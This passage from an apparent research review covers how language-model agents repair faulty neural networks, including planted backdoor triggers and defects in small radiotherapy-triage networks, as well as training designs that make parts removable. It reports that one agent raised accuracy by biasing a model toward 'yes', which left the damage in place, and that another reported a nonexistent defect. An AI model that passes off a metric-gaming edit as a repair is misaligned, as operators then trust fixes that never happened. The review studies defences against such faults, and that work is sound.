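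This comparison favours the agent because the researchers chose the new faults knowing what the script could do. Adding five checks would let the script handle these faults too, but someone would first have to think of those checks, which the agent worked out from the evidence.

The models were public, so the agent might have memorized their weights. As a control, Li and colleagues trained the segmentation model further and rearranged its internal channels without changing its function. The agent repaired eight of nine faulty versions of this private model, so it wasn't relying on memorized weights, though it could still use general knowledge of what such networks look like.

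Published repairs by language models should be compared with what a script can do. Fan and colleagues reported that a language model had repaired noise written over a few rows of a weight matrix. When Li and colleagues planted a similar fault in vision models, a script that deletes unusually large rows recovered 94–100% of the loss. The models were different, so the script might not have worked in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

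### Clues that the researchers leave behind

Planting a fault can also leave traces that a natural fault wouldn't. In *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly planted faults in two small models that answer questions about images, SmolVLM and LFM2-VL. He multiplied some rows of a weight matrix by constants, added noise to another matrix and reversed the sign of some rows in a third. GPT-6 Astra received the damaged weights, 16 labelled examples and a limited number of test scores.

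The models' weights were originally in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the files stored them as 32-bit numbers, so the last 16 bits of every original weight were zero. Aluguvelly calculated the scaling and noise faults in 32-bit arithmetic, which made some of those bits nonzero. Only damaged weights had nonzero bits there, so the agent could find most of the damage without understanding what the weights did.

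The same bits helped the agent reverse the scaling. It looked for a factor that would turn every weight in a row back into an exact bfloat16 value when divided out. Twice or half the right factor also passes this test, because doubling or halving a bfloat16 number normally gives another bfloat16 number. The agent therefore chose the factor that made the row's overall size similar to that of undamaged rows.

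Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights to 16 bits, which changed each weight by at most 0.4%. Both models gave the same answer to every test question as before rounding, but the agent could no longer repair them.

| Weights given to the agent | SmolVLM, before and after | LFM2-VL, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damaged, not rounded | 38.5% to 83.9% | 55.5% to 72.5% |
| Damaged, then rounded | 38.5% to 38.8% | 53.8% to 57.5% |
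| Accuracy before any damage | 83.3% | 75.0% |

When Aluguvelly marked the damaged weights again in their last bits, the agent went back to editing them, and SmolVLM's accuracy rose from 46.9% to 72.9% in a smaller test. Marking decoys did not improve accuracy. When decoys had random last bits, the agent still edited mainly damaged weights in four of six sessions, and accuracy rose to 56.5%. So the agent can sometimes use evidence other than the last bits, but less well.

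Some signs of the fault remain after rounding. If we multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 7 by 1.4 and round, we get 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, with gaps at 2, 5 and 9. Rescaled weights have similar gaps. On SmolVLM, the agent used this evidence only after Aluguvelly added a sentence to the prompt naming a suitable statistic. He could do this because he knew the fault. On LFM2-VL, where the scale factors were larger, the agent found the rescaled rows without help in most sessions, but it didn't find the noise in any session. Exchanging rows or columns leaves no gaps, and the agent never found that fault without help.

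An edit can raise accuracy without repairing the damage. One damaged version of LFM2-VL answered "no" to 94 of 96 yes-or-no questions. The agent made the numbers that represent "yes" 15% larger, which left the damage in place but raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points because the model now answered "yes" 62 times. Aluguvelly recommends that every study of weight repair report the number format and include a rounded copy as a control.

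Unusual bits can't explain most of Li and colleagues' results, because flipping kernels, shuffling channels and exchanging blocks only rearrange existing weights. But these faults leave unusually tidy patterns, and real damage may be less regular.

### Learned defects in a medical network

Faults that can be exactly reversed don't include defects that a network learns during training. Nusrat and Nusrat planted such defects through the training data. Their networks decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. Each network has only 433 weights and constants and should follow a protocol of four rules. For example, a request needs a physicist if its dose limit for the spinal cord is below the lowest achievable dose.

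The researchers hid a rule from the network by training it on examples in which that rule never applied without another one, so the network could ignore the hidden rule. Other networks learned a threshold shifted by 3 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) or a hidden trigger. Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights, but had no tools or data and couldn't run the networks.

The language model correctly identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 networks and repaired all 16, usually by changing about three numbers. It missed two of the three triggers. Fourteen of the repairs introduced no new errors in about 420,000 test requests. Fine-tuning repaired all 18 networks within seconds but changed nearly every weight, so a physicist could check the language model's small edits more easily than the fine-tuned weights.

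The shifted threshold is simple enough to follow by hand. Let s be the shortfall in Gy between the dose limit for the spinal cord and the lowest achievable dose. A neuron that detects it computes, in simplified form,

ReLU(w × s/10 + b),

so it becomes active when s exceeds −10b/w. With w = 2 and b = −0.54, this happens at 2.7 Gy. The protocol requires it at 0, and setting b to 0 corrects it. In the networks with this defect, the first such neuron became active at between 2.5 and 2.7 Gy, and the repairs changed only the constants of one to three neurons.

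Two simple calculations find the same threshold and the hidden rules without a language model. The second works because a network that doesn't apply a rule has weak weights on that rule's inputs. However, the researchers chose both calculations knowing which defects they had planted, while the language model had to choose its own. Anyone who can write the protocol as a program can detect defects better by testing the networks against it. This took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks in the main experiment and exposed every defective one.

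#### Repairs that fail in 16-bit arithmetic

Some of the edits contained weights as large as 20 million, which made a neuron act like a switch. These edits worked in the arithmetic the researchers used for testing, but many networks run in 16-bit arithmetic to save time, and the common half-precision format can't represent numbers above 65,504.

Every repair with a weight of 100,000 or more failed in this format. In all but one of these cases, the network's score became undefined and every request went to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. Accuracy fell to 24.8%. A repairer therefore has to test an edit in the number format the network will use.

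#### Failing to clear a healthy network

Opus 5.5 had more trouble with healthy networks. It cleared two of the five without being forced to answer. It called a third healthy only after time ran out, and described that verdict as tentative. It never reached a verdict on the fourth. In the fifth, it reported a defect that didn't exist, and its edit made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

In the experiments on vision models, the same language model left all 21 healthy networks unchanged. It could run those networks and measure the effect of an edit before submitting it, while here it had to calculate outputs by hand. A safety filter also interrupted the audits of healthy networks more often, so the lack of tests may not explain the whole difference. Either way, an operator shouldn't apply an untested edit, especially if the agent gave a diagnosis only because it had to answer.

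### From planted faults to real ones

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer, but this also makes the problem easier. They usually choose faults that are large enough to measure, occur alone and have a known solution. Faults in real networks may not meet these conditions. Four of the medical networks had a second defect that the researchers hadn't planned. When a request's only problem was a missing anatomical structure, these networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Opus 5.5 repaired the planted defect in all four networks but never reported the second one, much as the vision agent overlooked the flipped kernel.

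The Qwen repair is still the best evidence on a fault that nobody planted. It shows that a language model can sometimes find a narrow cause and remove much of a serious failure, but it was one session on one small model, and much of the gain depends on the sampling settings. The planted faults provide stronger evidence that an agent can find causes it wasn't told to look for, at least when the network contains a good record of normal behaviour or has simple rules. Nobody knows how closely the planted faults resemble real ones, so it is unclear how often agents will succeed with real faults.

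Li and colleagues recommend that an operator who still has the original model compare it with the faulty one before using an agent. Without the original, an agent is most useful for a fault that existing scripts don't recognise. Once the agent's diagnosis has passed tests on new inputs, an engineer can add a check for that fault to a script and won't need the agent the next time it occurs.

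## Networks trained so that parts can be removed or replaced

All the repairs described so far start with a finished network, whose abilities sit wherever training put them. A developer can instead plan for repairs by training the network so that a chosen topic or data source has its own part. If that part later proves harmful, an operator can delete it, ideally without retraining the network.

### Assigning a topic to chosen weights

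Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which weights learn from which training examples. Their method leaves the forward pass unchanged and blocks gradients at chosen places in the backward pass. If a is a neuron's activation and the mask m is 0 or 1, the training program replaces a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals a, so the network's output stays the same. With m = 1, the neuron's incoming weights learn from the example as usual. With m = 0, they learn nothing from it. To store a topic in certain neurons, the developer sets m to 0 for the other neurons in the same layers whenever the example is about that topic.

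The largest test used a language model with 0.7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deletion of these neurons alone damaged the whole model, raising its loss by 1.69 on a collection of hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on ordinary text for 32 steps to restore its general ability. To test whether the virology knowledge would return, they also trained it for 20 steps on two of the biology texts. After that, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The deleted neurons had evidently stored something specific to virology, but the model still needed retraining after they were deleted, which keeping virology in a separate part was supposed to avoid.

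*Selective gradient masking* avoids this by training the network to work without the part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed it in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and described it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They assign some neurons and attention heads to the unwanted topic and treat three groups of training texts differently.

| Training text | Assigned weights in the forward pass | Weights that learn |
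| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | on | assigned weights only |
| Labelled as another topic | off | all other weights |
| No label | on | all weights |

After training, the developer sets the assigned weights to zero. The rest of the network has already learned from the texts in the second row to work without those weights.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each block, they assigned one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons to biology, which made up 3.7% of the training text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

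After deletion, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than either filtered model. On general topics, its loss was slightly higher than a model trained on everything, equivalent to training with 5–6% less computation. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, its loss was between those of the two filtered models, so it kept some of the related knowledge that strict filtering removed.

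The researchers also measured how much training would restore the models' ability to predict biology text. They fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it did this as well as the model trained on everything. The first row of the table shows a model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's representations of an unwanted topic.

| How biology was removed | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
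| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles left out | 325 | 85 million |
| Related subjects left out too | 350 | 92 million |
| Assigned weights deleted | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning after the deletion took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained, so most of the knowledge seems to be gone. Deletion worked slightly better than leaving only the biology articles out of training, but this may be because the model with the deletion performed slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this, the two models relearned at about the same rate in the later stages.

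### Why unlabelled text gathers in the assigned part

Even if leaving out the biology articles works about as well, a developer might still train a removable part because a single training run then produces two models, one with the biology knowledge and one without. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the full version to trusted users, such as medical researchers.

The other reason is *absorption*: the assigned part also tends to learn related material that is unlabelled. Suppose two weights, a in the assigned part and b outside it, start at 0, and their sum should be 1 for one topic. Each training step adds a small multiple of the remaining error, 1 − a − b, to every weight that may learn. Labelled examples change only a, while unlabelled ones change both. If one example in five is unlabelled and the examples are well mixed, b grows about a fifth as fast as a. Training ends near a = 0.83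 and b = 0.17, so deleting a reduces the sum from 1 to about 0.17.

With filtering, there is no a, so training on the unlabelled examples keeps changing b until it reaches 1. Absorption depends on both weights contributing to the prediction, because a then reduces the error that training would otherwise correct by changing b.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention trees or forests. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 of the stories. Another design, DEMix, sent each story to one of two experts. The unlabelled stories trained the expert that the researchers meant to keep, so deleting the other one failed to remove the ability. However, routing made the model worse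 at predicting other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the rest of the network learns from data meant for the assigned part. They trained a 64-million-weight model on stories in English and Spanish and left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the assigned part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, only 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny. They also found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the assigned weights, as absorption predicts.

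Behaviours can be separated in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to move around a 5 × 5 grid with two kinds of target, one wanted and one unwanted. The network had an expert for each kind. When the researchers knew which kind of target the network had reached, they let only the matching expert learn. They had this information for 5% of attempts, and using only the expert for the wanted target then worked about as well as other methods that had six times as much information. The setting is very simple, and the method works only if the remaining expert can act sensibly alone.

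### Giving each data source its own expert

A developer can also divide a network by the source of its training data. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities describe a mixture-of-experts model whose experts learn from separate data sets. They first trained a 7-billion-weight model on public web text. For each of seven other data sets, including news, code and mathematics, they copied the model's neuron blocks to make a new expert. They then trained the new expert alongside the original one, which they kept fixed along with the attention layers.

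The fixed public model helps the experts work together even though they never train together. In a smaller test with four experts, leaving out this step lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8. Each new expert also learns its own row of the router's weights. The developer combines the experts by stacking these rows and removes an expert by deleting it and its row. No other weights were trained on that expert's data, so deletion removes all of the data's influence.

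This guarantee is stronger than the one gradient routing gives, but it covers only the data, so the model may keep an ability after the expert trained on that data is removed. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. But the public model, which had no news in its training data, already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the complete system, so most of that ability didn't depend on the news expert. Mathematics would be a more demanding test, because the public model scored 8.2 and the complete system 48.5.

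FlexOlmo is by far the largest model in this section, with 37 billion weights, of which it uses 20 billion for each token. Keeping the data separate seems to lower performance only slightly. In the test with four experts, the system averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of training computation and 51.5 with twice as much. However, a version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per token as a model without experts.

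### Separating parts after training

Limiting the number of connections in a network makes its parts easier to separate later, without requiring the developer to assign topics or data sources in advance. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

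The researchers then looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. They fixed each part outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted the training text equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, needed only nine connections.

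Deleting the circuits severely reduced performance on their tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. But a repair must also leave the network's other functions unchanged. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task used nine of them. The other 32 may serve other functions. Gao and colleagues also found that concepts in more complex tasks were often spread over several parts that also did other jobs.

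The circuits may be more useful for diagnosis, because working out how one operates can reveal a learned defect. One model determined how to close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. A test confirmed the prediction, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in weight-sparse models have understandable functions, far more than in ordinary models.

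Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, which is too much for most uses. Making a model sparser reduces its ability, but enlarging it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its ability and makes its circuits smaller. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

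Image classifiers can be divided in a more obvious way, by class. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) split ordinary trained classifiers into one module per class, extending their 2020 method for networks without convolutional layers. To make a module for cats, for example, they run pictures of cats through the network and remove the neurons that output zero for every picture. They then restore some neurons using pictures of other classes, so that the module can also recognise what isn't a cat. Finally, they merge all the other classes into a single answer, "not a cat".

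Pan and Rajan tested nine classifiers with 21 to 57 convolutional layers. Using all the modules together instead of the original network lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points, and by 6.7 points in the worst case. Replacing a module with one from another classifier trained on the same data set changed accuracy little. Using modules from a different data set lowered top-five accuracy (how often the correct class was among the top five answers) by 7 points.

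However, each of these modules contains a large part of the original network, with an average overlap of 0.63 on a scale where 1 means identical. A neuron that several classes need appears in several modules. Copying these neurons lets an operator replace one class without changing the others, but running all the modules takes more computation than running one network. The operator also needs a second classifier that handles the faulty class correctly.

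### Rehearsing edits during training

Training can also make a network easier to edit without dividing it into parts. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) describes *Edit-Ready Training*, which practises, during training, the small changes that language models usually make to the last layer of an image classifier. Each practice change moves a concept, such as one species of bird, from class y to class t. The method averages the last layer's inputs over images of the concept and over other images, and uses the difference to choose a direction d. It then adds βd to the weights for class t and subtracts βd from those for class y, where β is just large enough to change the answer.

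Suppose the weights are (2, 1) for class y and (0, 1) for class t, and the concept's features are (1, 0). The scores are 2 and 0, so the network predicts y. With d = (1, 0) and β = 1.5, the weights become (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 1), and the network predicts t by 1.5 to 0.5. An image with the features (0, 1) keeps its scores. But an image with the features (0.5, 1), which should stay in class y, also moves to class t, because its scores for y and t change from 2 and 1 to 1.25 and 1.75.

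The training program adds the rehearsed edit's side effects to the loss, along with its failures to move new images of the concept. It then adjusts all the network's weights by gradient descent and discards the edit. This favours features that overlap less, so later edits can be more precise.

In the tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 edited the finished networks without gradients. Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit by the share of target images it corrected minus the share of other images it spoiled. The table shows the three settings where ordinary networks were hardest to edit and the average over all nine settings.

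| Task and network | Astra, ordinary training | Astra, Edit-Ready | Opus, ordinary training | Opus, Edit-Ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving a bird species, ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Moving a bird species, Vision Transformer | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Correcting confused classes, ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Average of nine settings | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

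The special training made little difference in the four settings that were already easy, and two weaker language models showed no reliable average gain from it. Editing also still had side effects, lowering overall accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points regardless of how the researchers had trained the networks.

An older method from *Editable Neural Networks* (2020), which rehearses gradient steps, averaged 0.71 with Astra and 0.68 with Opus. These averages were not significantly below those of Edit-Ready Training, so rehearsing edits in general may matter more than imitating a particular editor's edits. The older method can also prepare an existing network, which took less than 48 hours on one GPU for large image classifiers.

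### Choosing boundaries before the fault is known

A developer has to choose the boundaries between parts before training, but many learned defects are unexpected. To assign neurons to Qwen3.5-0.8B's reasoning loops, its developers would have had to expect the loops and label some examples. A hidden backdoor is even harder to plan for, because the model's owner doesn't know the trigger.

Absorption partly answers this objection. The developer still has to choose the topic in advance, but doesn't have to find every example of it, and the labels can be narrower than the topic itself. In the virology test, the loss on biology texts stayed 0.17 above its original level even when Cloud and colleagues left out the 20 tokens they had routed, so the removal had affected more than those words.

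Dividing the network by data source requires less foresight. If an attacker poisoned one contributor's data, the operator of a model like FlexOlmo could switch off one expert at a time and see whether the failure disappeared, even without knowing the trigger. Nobody has tested this on FlexOlmo, and it wouldn't help if the defect came from the public data or from a combination of sources.

Edit-Ready Training requires the developer to anticipate the kind of edit but not the particular fault. Ropinski and Kranz tested it on concepts they had left out of the rehearsals. It also helped correct some real mistakes, in which the classifiers had learned to confuse one class with another, although the rehearsals had only moved concepts between classes. In the deletion tests, by contrast, the researchers removed Spanish, biology or news, which they had chosen beforehand and which worked properly.

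Even a well-chosen boundary can't fully separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge, and Cloud and colleagues point out that removing one may unavoidably harm the others. A developer therefore has to decide how much related knowledge to give up, as with medicine and chemistry in the biology test. Deletion also doesn't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be vulnerable to this.

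This kind of training adds overhead even if the fault never occurs. An overhead of 5–6% may be acceptable for a topic the developer already knows is dangerous. It is harder to justify for a long list of possible faults, especially since Shilov and colleagues tested only one removable topic per model.
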